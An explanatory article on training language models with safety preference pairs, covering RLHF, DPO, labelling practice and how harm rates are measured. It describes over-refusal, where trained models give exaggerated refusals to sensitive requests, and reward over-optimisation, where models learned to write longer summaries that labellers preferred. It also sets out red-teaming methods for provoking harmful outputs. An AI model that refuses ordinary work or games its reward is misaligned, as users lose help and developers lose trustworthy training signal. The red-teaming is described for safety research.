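# Training language models on preference pairs to reduce harmful outputs

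## Harmful outputs, preference pairs and the training loop

A chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Developers then train it further so that it answers requests usefully and withholds dangerous help. For the second aim, they rely heavily on preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking which is better by a stated criterion. When the aim is to reduce harm, the better response is the safer one. Training on thousands of such pairs makes the safer kind of response more probable. Developers often repeat the process with fresh prompts and the newly trained model, and measure whether harmful responses become rarer. If they do, developers still have to establish how much of the decline the pairs caused.

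### Harmful outputs and where they come from

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, divides disallowed material into three groups. The only prohibited content, which the model must never produce, is sexual content involving minors. Restricted content covers private information about people and detailed, usable instructions for illegal or dangerous acts, and claiming an educational or historical purpose does not make it acceptable. Much depends on the level of detail, so a model may name the chemical components of methamphetamine and warn of its dangers, but may not supply quantities, temperatures or reaction times. Sensitive content, such as erotica or gore, is acceptable in some settings, for example medical ones. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that the company still treats the document as its formal framework.

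Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies harmful outputs differently. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers harmful statements, harmful artefacts such as essays or code, and harmful actions such as web searches. It sets a higher standard for outputs nobody requested than for those a user asked for. It also treats harm the model does directly as worse than harm someone else freely does with its help, much as a locksmith who burgles a house is more to blame than one whose student does.

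Refusing is sometimes the wrong answer. When a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, OpenAI classes a flat refusal as a violation. Declining an acceptable request is called over-refusal, and it matters because a model that declined every request would produce no harmful outputs but would be useless.

Some influential training data was collected without a written definition of "harmful". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers apply their own sense of the word. Any reported reduction in harm therefore depends on whose criterion is used to judge it.

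Language models produce harmful text because of what Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call an objective mismatch: initial training teaches the model to reproduce the statistics of a huge body of text, while its users want help with particular goals. Text from the internet includes insults, falsehoods and instructions for crimes, and next-word prediction does not treat those passages as worse than any others.

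Training for helpfulness alone does not fix this, and can make it worse. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, gave about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. The advantage disappeared without that request, and when the researchers asked for maximally biased text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 models of the same size. OpenAI acknowledged in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that a model that follows instructions well is easier to misuse unless it also learns to refuse some of them.

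Anthropic saw the same conflict in its own models. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only for helpfulness were "far easier to red-team", meaning that it was easier to write prompts that made them produce harmful output. They also trained models to predict which of two responses people would prefer. A model trained mainly on helpfulness judgements did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness judgements. The more helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery, for example, is usually the more harmful one, so developers who want a model to be both helpful and harmless need data on both.

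### One prompt through a full round

A round is one cycle of generating responses, labelling them and retraining. It usually begins with a model that has already been trained to imitate example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the prompt is OpenAI's example of a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim.

The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Sampling from it twice can produce two different responses. For example, one might explain how to trace the signature, while the other declines and describes how to appeal against an insurer's decision. A labeller, either a person or another model, marks the appeal advice as safer. The prompt, the two responses and the label form a preference pair.

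Developers next train a reward model on many such pairs. The reward model scores a single response, and training adjusts it until the responses that labellers preferred tend to score higher. It can then score responses that no labeller has seen, which is its main practical value. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train their reward model and another 31,000, with no human labels, to train the policy against it.

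In the policy update, the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. If either method works as intended, the policy becomes less likely to give the tracing instructions and more likely to give the appeal advice.

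In RLHF, developers normally keep a fixed copy of the model, the reference model, and penalise the policy for drifting from it. They need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement and becomes unreliable on text unlike its training data. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an experiment in which researchers varied the strength of the penalty for models that summarised Reddit posts, then asked people to assess the summaries. Past a certain point, more optimisation made the summaries worse, and one post about taking up gymnastics was summarised as garbled abuse. Raising the reward model's score beyond the point where real quality stops improving is called over-optimisation.

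After training, developers test the policy on held-out prompts, which they have kept out of every stage of training, including the reward model's. A better answer about the doctor's signature would prove little, since the policy has trained on that prompt. Developers sample responses to the held-out prompts, and a judge, which can be a person, classifier or language model, decides whether each response is harmful.

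The next round starts from the updated policy. Fresh pairs are useful because the old ones increasingly compare responses the policy no longer gives. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly once a week partly for this reason.

### Why developers collect comparisons

A developer could instead ask people to write ideal answers. Supervised fine-tuning uses such examples, and Chaudhari and colleagues note that leading models typically go through it before RLHF. The research paper on the Reddit experiment, also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), points out a weakness: the imitation objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. In an answer to a risky prompt, one extra sentence of instructions can matter more than a complete change of tone.

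People can also recognise answers that are better than the ones people write. In the Reddit experiment, models trained on comparisons produced summaries that labellers preferred to the original posters' own. This evidence is limited, because the posters were not professional writers and OpenAI did not test spending the same budget on high-quality written examples.

Scores are also difficult to use because everyone who gives them must agree on what each number means. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate responses for harm from 1 to 5. From the same ratings, 4.6% of responses were harmful with a cutoff of 3, but only 1.3% were when only the maximum score counted. Human raters also have to decide where "slightly harmful" ends, whereas a person choosing between two responses needs no such threshold. Bai and colleagues argue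 more generally that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to turn into rules.

A comparison, however, gives only relative information. If both responses contain working instructions for a bomb, one is still labeled as preferred. Some developers therefore train a cost model, a reward model for harm whose zero point separates safe from unsafe responses. For this they need labels that judge each response separately as well as labels that compare the two.

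### Origins

Chaudhari and colleagues recount that researchers popularised learning from human preferences in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. The 2020 Reddit work applied the method to summarisation, a language task where quality is hard to define. About 80 contractors compared summaries, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) trained on their choices outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human summaries.

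InstructGPT followed in January 2022 and extended the method from summaries to the wide range of requests OpenAI's customers sent. Its labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The gains in safety, as measured by toxicity, were much smaller.

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made harm a separate target by running two tasks side by side. In one, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. The first collection held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The later weekly rounds, a well-known early example of repeated training, lasted about five weeks and added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons but no red-teaming ones.

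### The harm rate

The usual measure of success is the harm rate, the share of responses to a given prompt set that a given judge labels harmful. When the prompts are attacks, researchers call it the attack success rate. The rate depends as much on the prompts, the judge and the sampling settings as on the model.

The same model can have different measured harm rates depending on how it is tested. Suppose a model always refuses 80 of 100 test prompts and has a one-in-five chance of giving a harmful answer to each of the other 20. With one response per prompt and a perfect judge, the expected harm rate is 4%. If the tester drops 50 of the prompts that the model always refuses, the rate doubles to 8%. If the tester keeps all 100 prompts but uses a judge that wrongly flags three refusals because they mention bombs, the rate is 7%. If the tester uses all 100 prompts and a perfect judge, but draws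 ten responses per prompt and counts a prompt as failed when any of them is harmful, the rate is about 18%.

Published tests contain examples of each of these shifts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included requests for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable policy. An earlier team had reported a harm rate of 31% on this set for Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, with one response per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt at a highly random setting, counted a prompt if any of its responses was harmful, and got 83%. Their judge differed from the earlier one, but they expected the two to agree on most responses.

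Changing only the judge can shift the measured rate just as much. Wan and colleagues applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two models and obtained rates between 1.9% and 7.7%. The problem persists with recent models. In *X-AgentRed* (2026), a red-teaming study of AI agents that work across several online services, GPT-5.6 Sol's harmful outcome rate on the same scenarios was 46.0% with Anthropic's Opus 5 as the judge and 23.6% with GPT-5.6 as the judge.

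Sampling also adds noise. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the responses are. Responses were classed as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and the class changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. These changes can cancel out in an average over many prompts, so they affect conclusions about single prompts more than the overall rate. They distort results much more when a tester counts the worst of many responses.

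The judge's errors matter little in a comparison of one model before and after training if they stay constant, but training can change how often the judge errs by changing how the model phrases its answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally safe systems, each of which responds harmfully half the time, and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. If the judge catches 76% of the harmful responses from one system and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful responses is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the other system, its measured rate is 60%.

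### What else could lower the rate

The Reddit experiment showed a real improvement, but part of it came from longer summaries. Labellers tended to prefer these, and the models learned to write to the maximum length. When OpenAI controlled for length, the share of comparisons that its 6.7-billion-parameter model won against human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%. Bai and colleagues warned of a different complication in their weekly rounds, because their crowdworkers had probably improved during the project.

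When a harm rate falls after a round of training on preference pairs, there are five main possible explanations besides the pairs having made the model safer. The later test may have contained easier prompts. The judge may have been lenient, or may have missed the kinds of harm that the new model still produces. The model may have begun to refuse more requests of every kind, including acceptable ones. The test items, or close variants of them, may have appeared in the training data. Or the developer may have made other training changes in the same round, in which case the comparison needs a control arm, a model trained identically except for the one factor under test.

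## How safety preference pairs are collected and labelled

Anyone who builds a set of safety preference pairs has to decide who writes the prompts, which models generate the responses, what question the labellers answer and which pairs to keep. Anthropic in 2022, Meta in 2023 and a group at Peking University in 2024 made these decisions differently and published the details. More recent projects have used language models for much of the writing and labelling.

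### Who writes the prompts

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with a model and try to make it say offensive or harmful things. The workers received a short list of example topics but otherwise chose their own, so the prompts reflect what they thought to try and what they were paid for. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one thing after another, because they earned more by finishing more tasks. The researchers found no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python.

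Meta's annotators also wrote their own prompts. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta instructed them to focus on adversarial requests when collecting safety data. Meta chose a simple two-way comparison mainly because it allowed a wide variety of prompts. The company collected labels in weekly batches and ended with about 1.4 million comparisons for helpfulness and safety combined.

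For *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) at Peking University started with public collections of risky prompts. They then attacked each newly trained model themselves and added the prompts that succeeded. By the third round, 636 of about 5,550 prompts came from these attacks.

A related project at the same university, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), released 44,600 prompts, 77.6% of them written by models. For each category of harm, the researchers gave a model some human-written examples and asked for three new prompts of increasing severity. They then had a model add a plausible motive. For example, a bare question about dumping industrial wastewater became one from a factory owner tired of paying treatment fees. This method fills rare categories with little human effort, but the dangerous requests a model writes may differ from those people actually type.

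### Which models supply the responses

For its base dataset, Anthropic drew both responses in each pair from a single model with 52 billion parameters. Meta sampled from two variants of its model and varied the temperature so that annotators would see a wider range of answers. It also switched to the latest variants before each round of training.

Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt from the model they were training, then compared every response with every other. With *k* responses, this gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so three responses yield three pairs and six yield fifteen. Sampling extra responses is an easy way to get more pairs, but because these pairs share responses, they carry less independent information than the same number of pairs from separate prompts.

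Two samples from one model are often nearly identical, so the labeller has little to compare. Ji and colleagues therefore generated one response and then ten candidates for the second. They shortlisted the three candidates least similar to the first response, removed garbled text and randomly picked one of those left. They generated the responses with Llama models that were trained to follow instructions but were not finished chat products.

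### What the labeller is asked

Anthropic's red-teamers saw two responses at each turn and picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues explain that showing two responses gave red-teamers twice as many chances to catch a failure. The chosen response then became part of the conversation, so a red-teamer who found a weakness could pursue it.

For a single pair, asking which response is more harmful gives the same information as asking which is safer. The two questions lead to increasingly different data over a conversation, because each harmful choice becomes the context for the next turn. Bai and colleagues concluded that, after the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request looks like. The data contained examples of what to avoid but few examples of good replies.

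Early versions of the trained models showed this effect, giving the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues reasoned that training had over-optimised harmlessness while helpfulness lagged behind. In their view, a reply like "I can't answer that" is already close to the least harmful option, and a model only has to recognise risky requests to produce it, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The reward model's scores fit this account. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's responses scored near the top of the range found in the training pairs, while on ordinary prompts its scores were unremarkable. However, Anthropic did not train a comparison model on pairs collected the other way, so the explanation is plausible but was not tested directly.

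The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also advised other developers to let labellers choose the better response, so that a model could learn to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. In early trials, however, workers who were trying to provoke harmful responses found it confusing to reward the least harmful one, and they made mistakes.

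Meta's annotators chose the better of two responses and graded the strength of their preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". They judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks, each with its own written guidelines. In the safety task, they also recorded whether each response was safe.

Dai and colleagues took this separation further by asking workers for both kinds of judgement about the same pair. The workers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech and animal abuse, and could call it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the two responses twice, once for harm and once for helpfulness. The separate labels let the researchers train the policy to be as helpful as possible subject to a limit on harm. The workers found the distinction hard to grasp at first, so the researchers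 wrote two guides with examples.

Ji and colleagues expanded the list to 19 categories and added three levels of severity. Minor harm is limited and people can recover from it without outside help, moderate harm requires a government or professional response, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. Under privacy, for example, accidentally revealing a friend's contact details is minor, disclosing someone's health records is moderate, and leaking millions of sensitive records is severe. Annotators still had to choose the safer response when two were equally severe.

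This dataset's helpfulness guidelines also address the weakness of Anthropic's pairs. When someone asks how to hurt people with sulphuric acid, a refusal that explains the danger and gives first-aid advice ranks above a bare "Sorry, I can't help you." Training on such pairs encourages a model to give the fuller refusal.

### Which pairs are kept

Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons in which the worker expressed the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally. Meta kept weak preferences but excluded every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed that people would prefer safer responses. Excluding these pairs removes some labelling errors, but also any real disagreement about whether the safer answer was better.

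In Meta's remaining safety data, the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in only 18% of pairs. Both responses were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. When both are safe, annotators have to decide on finer points. Helpfulness seems to be one of them, since Touvron and colleagues found that adding 10% helpfulness data to the safety reward model's training was especially useful for these pairs.

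Meta's safety reward model was much less accurate on pairs where annotators had graded the preference as weak. It agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of test pairs graded "significantly better", 76.3% of those graded "better", 65.7% of those graded "slightly better" and 55.3% of the near-ties, where guessing would score 50%. Its overall accuracy was 64.5%, so more than half of the test pairs must have carried one of the two weakest grades. Annotators also agreed with one another less often on similar responses, which partly explains the low accuracy on near-ties. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model.

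The mix of pairs also changes as a model is retrained. Dai and colleagues counted the pairs in each of their three rounds:

| Round | Both safe | One safe, one unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,811 (41%) | 4,837 (15%) | 13,687 (44%) |
| 2 | 18,786 (62%) | 5,398 (18%) | 6,339 (21%) |
| 3 | 27,639 (83%) | 3,688 (11%) | 1,973 (6%) |

These counts show that later rounds can yield fewer direct contrasts between safe and unsafe answers, even when the total number of pairs is larger. They do not measure how much safer the model became, because the prompts changed between rounds. Red teaming helps offset the drop in contrasts by finding prompts on which the current model still fails.

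Checking labellers against the researchers' own judgements makes labels more consistent, but it also pulls the labels towards the researchers' view of harm. Dai and colleagues tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. They also sampled at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sampled labels. Anthropic selected crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing and did not filter them by the quality of their labels.

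Technical requests are particularly hard to label. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their crowdworkers knew enough to judge instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. Ji and colleagues told annotators to withdraw questions that required expert knowledge of subjects such as coding or physics. This avoids uninformed labels, but it probably leaves the dataset with few examples in areas where a detailed answer could do the most damage.

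### How often labellers agree

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time on a sample of roughly 320 pairs. The sample mixed helpfulness and harm comparisons, so the figure doesn't measure agreement about harm alone. The researchers suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

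An agreement rate of 63% could mean that about one label in four is wrong. Suppose every pair has a correct answer and two labellers each find it independently with probability *p*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 63% when *p* is about 75%. Some real disagreements are not mistakes, because people also differ about what counts as harmful.

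Asking about helpfulness and harm separately seems to make labelling more consistent. In the Safe RLHF project, crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness labels and 66.5% of harm labels. When the researchers asked for a single overall preference on responses from the first round, agreement was 61.7%. In the simple model above, this corresponds to *p* rising from about 74% with the combined question to 79% for harm and 81% for helpfulness. The researchers' approval rate for the labels was at least 90% with separate questions and below 80% with the combined one. Combined labels are probably less consistent because each worker has to weigh harm against helpfulness, and workers do so differently. Testing whether the more consistent labels also produce a safer model would require training on both kinds.

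Ji and colleagues report higher agreement, including 83.8% between crowdworkers and researchers. But their annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels and explanations before deciding. People who see the same suggestion tend to agree more often, whether or not it is right, so this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 63%.

Judging a response on its own is also difficult. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate how successful each of 1,000 attacks was. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. With the attacker's own rating included, kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

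### Six pairs from one prompt

Suppose again that a user wants to copy a doctor's signature, and that the model gives four responses:

- A gives step-by-step instructions for tracing the signature.
- B suggests practising from an old prescription, without further detail.
- C is a one-line refusal.
- D declines, then explains how to request an urgent signature from the surgery and how to appeal to the insurer.

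Four responses make six pairs. Labellers might disagree about some of them, but a reasonable set of labels would be:

| Pair | Safe responses | Anthropic: more harmful | Llama 2: safer, with grade | Safe RLHF: less harmful | Safe RLHF: more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Neither | A | B, slightly better | B | A |
| A, C | C | A | C, significantly better | C | A |
| A, D | D | A | D, significantly better | D | A |
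| B, C | C | B | C, better | C | B |
| B, D | D | B | D, better | D | D |
| C, D | Both | Too close, dropped | D, negligibly better | D, narrowly | D |

A reward model can learn from Anthropic's labels that A is worse than B and that both are worse than C and D, but no remaining pair ranks C against D. The reward model can therefore score the one-line refusal as highly as the useful alternative, and the policy can earn that score by giving a stock refusal to every risky request.

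Llama 2's grades also show that A is much worse than C, while B is only slightly better than A. They keep the comparison between C and D, but give it the grade on which Meta's safety reward model was barely better than guessing. Most of the training signal favouring D would have to come from Meta's separate helpfulness data.

The Safe RLHF labels clearly favour D over C on helpfulness. In four of the six pairs, the less harmful response is also the less helpful one, so a worker asked for one overall preference would have to weigh harm against helpfulness. The separate safety labels also mark B as unsafe, even though it is less harmful than A, so a cost model can place its zero point between B and C.

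Even the helpfulness column involves judgement. A labeller who considers the user's underlying problem might rank D above A. In a similar example from Ji and colleagues, a user asks how to bribe an official. In their labels, advice to consult a lawyer is both safer and more helpful than instructions for paying the bribe.

### Labels from models and rules

Human labelling is slow and expensive, and researchers have been replacing it since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. In this method, a language model critiques responses according to a list of written principles and supplies feedback that would otherwise come from people. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, object that a fixed list adapts poorly when a model begins to fail in new ways.

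Self-MOA automates the collection and labelling of preference pairs for small models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Its developers first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers, so that any safe behaviour would have to come from the new method. In each of 15 rounds, one helper model expands a sample of up to 1,000 attack prompts and another disguises their intent. The model under training gives several responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, then scores every response for safety, and another model scores it for helpfulness.

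To turn these scores into pairs, a program sorts the responses by helpfulness and matches the most helpful with the least helpful, the second most helpful with the second least helpful, and so on. It keeps a pair only if the responses differ enough on at least one of the two scores. If the helpfulness order in the signature example were A, D, B, C, the program would produce two pairs, A with C and D with B.

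In the pair of A and C, the program would mark A, the tracing instructions, as the preferred response because its preference label records only helpfulness. Training also uses the pair's safety scores, and the objective gives safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness a weight of 0.01. The word "preferred" in a dataset can therefore mislead readers who don't know how the training method uses it.

Saha and colleagues report that their models were 17.1% safer on attack prompts than models trained on about 70,000 human-labelled pairs, while using as little as one eleventh of the data. This shows that automatic labels can work for small models, but not that they are better than human labels, because the two datasets also differed in their prompts and in which models wrote the responses. If a classifier consistently misses one kind of harm, every affected pair will contain the same error, whereas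 the mistakes of many separate human labellers may partly cancel out.

Some datasets label preference pairs without having a human or machine compare the responses. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes datasets that mark the stronger model's answer as better. One public dataset from Intel always labels GPT-4's response as better than that of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. This rule takes almost no work to apply, but the labels record which model wrote each answer, not whether the answer was safe. Other rule-based methods score the text of each response against written criteria.

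### Pairs from the model itself and from other models

Wang and colleagues tested whether it matters who writes the responses. They used DPO to train copies of six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every copy used the same 10,000 prompts, but the pairs came from different sources. They then gave each trained model 100 harmful prompts and measured the attack success rate in two ways. In one, GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. In the other, a program searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a success.

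Averaged over the six models, the attack success rates were:

| Source of the pairs | GPT-4o as judge | Keyword matching |
|---|---|---|
| Own responses, best and worst picked by a reward model | 14% | 54% |
| Responses from six similar-sized models, picked the same way | 28% | 63% |
| Responses from eleven models, including larger ones and GPT-4o, picked the same way | 22% | 36% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
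| GPT-4o's response always preferred to the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's response always preferred to the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| The dataset's human-chosen response always preferred to the model's own | 57% | 86% |

The fairest comparison of response sources is between a model's own responses and those from six similar-sized models, because a reward model chose the pairs in both cases. When GPT-4o judged whether attacks succeeded, training on a model's own responses gave a lower attack success rate for all six models, and the average rate was half that of the other source. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed between sources, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the difference in safety.

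The gap is much larger when the preferred answer always comes from another source and the rejected one from the model itself. Wang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly. During training on these pairs, the DPO loss, which measures how poorly the model separates preferred from rejected responses, fell almost to zero within a few steps. The researchers infer that the models learned to recognise superficial differences in style rather than what made an answer safe.

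The researchers could not identify which differences were responsible. In a follow-up test on pairs that set human-chosen responses against a model's own, the attack success rate started at 51%. It was 49% after matching average lengths, 60% after removing formatting artefacts and 53% after matching the responses for relevance. The style explanation fits the training behaviour, but none of the obvious cues accounts for it.

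Similarity to the model's own writing does not fully explain the results either, because adding GPT-4o and four larger models to the pool made the responses more varied yet lowered the average attack success rate from 28% to 22%. Under keyword matching, this larger pool produced the lowest rate of all. Part of that result may reflect how the models phrase their answers, since a model can respond harmlessly without using a stock refusal. After training on pairs from the six-model pool, one Mistral model had an attack success rate of 89% by keyword matching and 3% with GPT-4o as the judge.

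Pairs can also be too similar. Across all the datasets, Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack success rates when their classifier could tell preferred and rejected responses apart moderately well. When it could barely tell them apart, the pairs seemed to give too weak or inconsistent a signal about safety, much as Meta's near-ties did for its reward model.

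## How preference pairs change a model's behaviour

Developers use thousands of preference pairs to change how likely a model is to give each response. RLHF does this in two steps. It first fits scores to the preference labels, then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

### From labels to scores

Most methods start from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that links comparisons to scores. It assumes that every response *y* to a prompt has a hidden score *r*(*y*), and that labellers prefer response A to response B with probability

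P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))] = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)).

Here exp is the exponential function, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, labellers choose each half the time. They choose a response that is one point ahead 73% of the time, and one that is three points ahead 95% of the time.

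A reward model estimates these scores. Dai and colleagues built theirs from a language model by replacing its final layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next word, with a layer that produces a single number. If *w* is the preferred response in a pair and *l* is the rejected one, the reward model's loss on that pair is

loss = −log σ(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss, so the pairs it ranks wrongly have the most influence.

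The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every response's score would leave it unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such a shift does not affect the best policy for RLHF either. A score alone therefore cannot show whether a response is safe.

### Raising the score without drifting too far

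In the second step of RLHF, developers look for the policy that maximises

average *r*(*y*) − β × KL(π, π₀).

The policy π gives response *y* probability π(*y*), and π₀ is the reference model. The average is over responses that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over the policy's responses. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model and is zero when the two are identical. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

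This problem has an exact solution:

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*.

*Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each response's new probability is therefore its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives the harmful one 30% of the time and the safe one 70% of the time. The reward model scores the safe response 0 and the harmful one −3, and β is 1. The harmful response then has a weight of 0.30 × exp(−3), or about 0.015, and the safe one has a weight of 0.70. The new probability of the harmful response is 0.015/0.715, or about 2.1%.

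The harmful response keeps a probability of 2.1% because reducing it to zero would increase the drift penalty by more than it would increase the reward. The objective is −0.336 at 2.1% and −0.357 at zero. The probability is 0.1% with a weaker penalty (β = 0.5) and 14% with a stronger one (β = 3).

How often the reference model gave the harmful response matters just as much. With β at 1, a three-point gap divides the odds of that response by about 20, whatever those odds were. If the reference model gave it 90% of the time, the new policy would still give it 31% of the time.

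Developers cannot apply the formula directly, because computing *Z* would require scoring every possible response. Instead, they approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Dai and colleagues applied the drift penalty at every token (a word or fragment of a word) and gave the policy its reward at the last token of a response.

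Dai and colleagues set β to 0.1. At that value, a three-point gap would in theory divide the odds of a harmful response by about ten trillion. Real training reduces the odds far less, and they chose a version of the model from before over-optimisation began. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than the harm rate a developer will measure. Dai and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the latest policy at the start of each round, so the penalty limited drift within a round but not across all three rounds.

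### Training on the pairs directly

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

*r*(*y*) = β log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and *Z* is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives

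DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − β log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))).

Every quantity in this loss is a probability that the policy or the reference model can compute. In the example above, the probability of the safe response rose from 70% to 97.9%, a log-ratio of 0.34, and that of the harmful one fell from 30% to 2.1%, a log-ratio of −2.66. The difference between the two log-ratios is 3, the same as the gap between the original scores.

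Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

DPO does not require the developer to train a reward model or generate responses during training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, compares the result to ordinary supervised learning. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a reward model to score new responses to unlabelled prompts. A developer using DPO has no reward model to do this, so the policy learns only from the pairs in the dataset.

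The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses in a pair, and leaves open what happens to all the others. In the example of the doctor's signature, suppose that the only training pair prefers the advice about an appeal to the tracing instructions. The model can also give a third response, the suggestion to practise from an old prescription. Both of the outcomes below have almost the same DPO loss, because the appeal advice is about 40 times as likely as the tracing instructions in each:

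| Response | Reference model | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal advice (safe) | 60% | 87.8% | 40% |
| Tracing instructions (harmful) | 30% | 2.2% | 1% |
| Practise from a prescription (harmful) | 10% | 10% | 59% |
| Total harmful | 40% | 12.2% | 60% |

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that training on preference pairs can make a real model less likely to give the preferred answer and more likely to give one with the opposite meaning. In their simplest test, they trained OLMo-1B, a small model, on one prompt at a time to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. They also used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a test of such requests fell from 74.4%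 to 33.4%.

The researchers traced the problem to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model. Removing those pairs prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the logarithm in the loss, which gives the rejected response more influence than the preferred one. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss can keep falling whatever happens to the preferred response's probability, so a falling DPO loss is poor evidence that a model has become safer.

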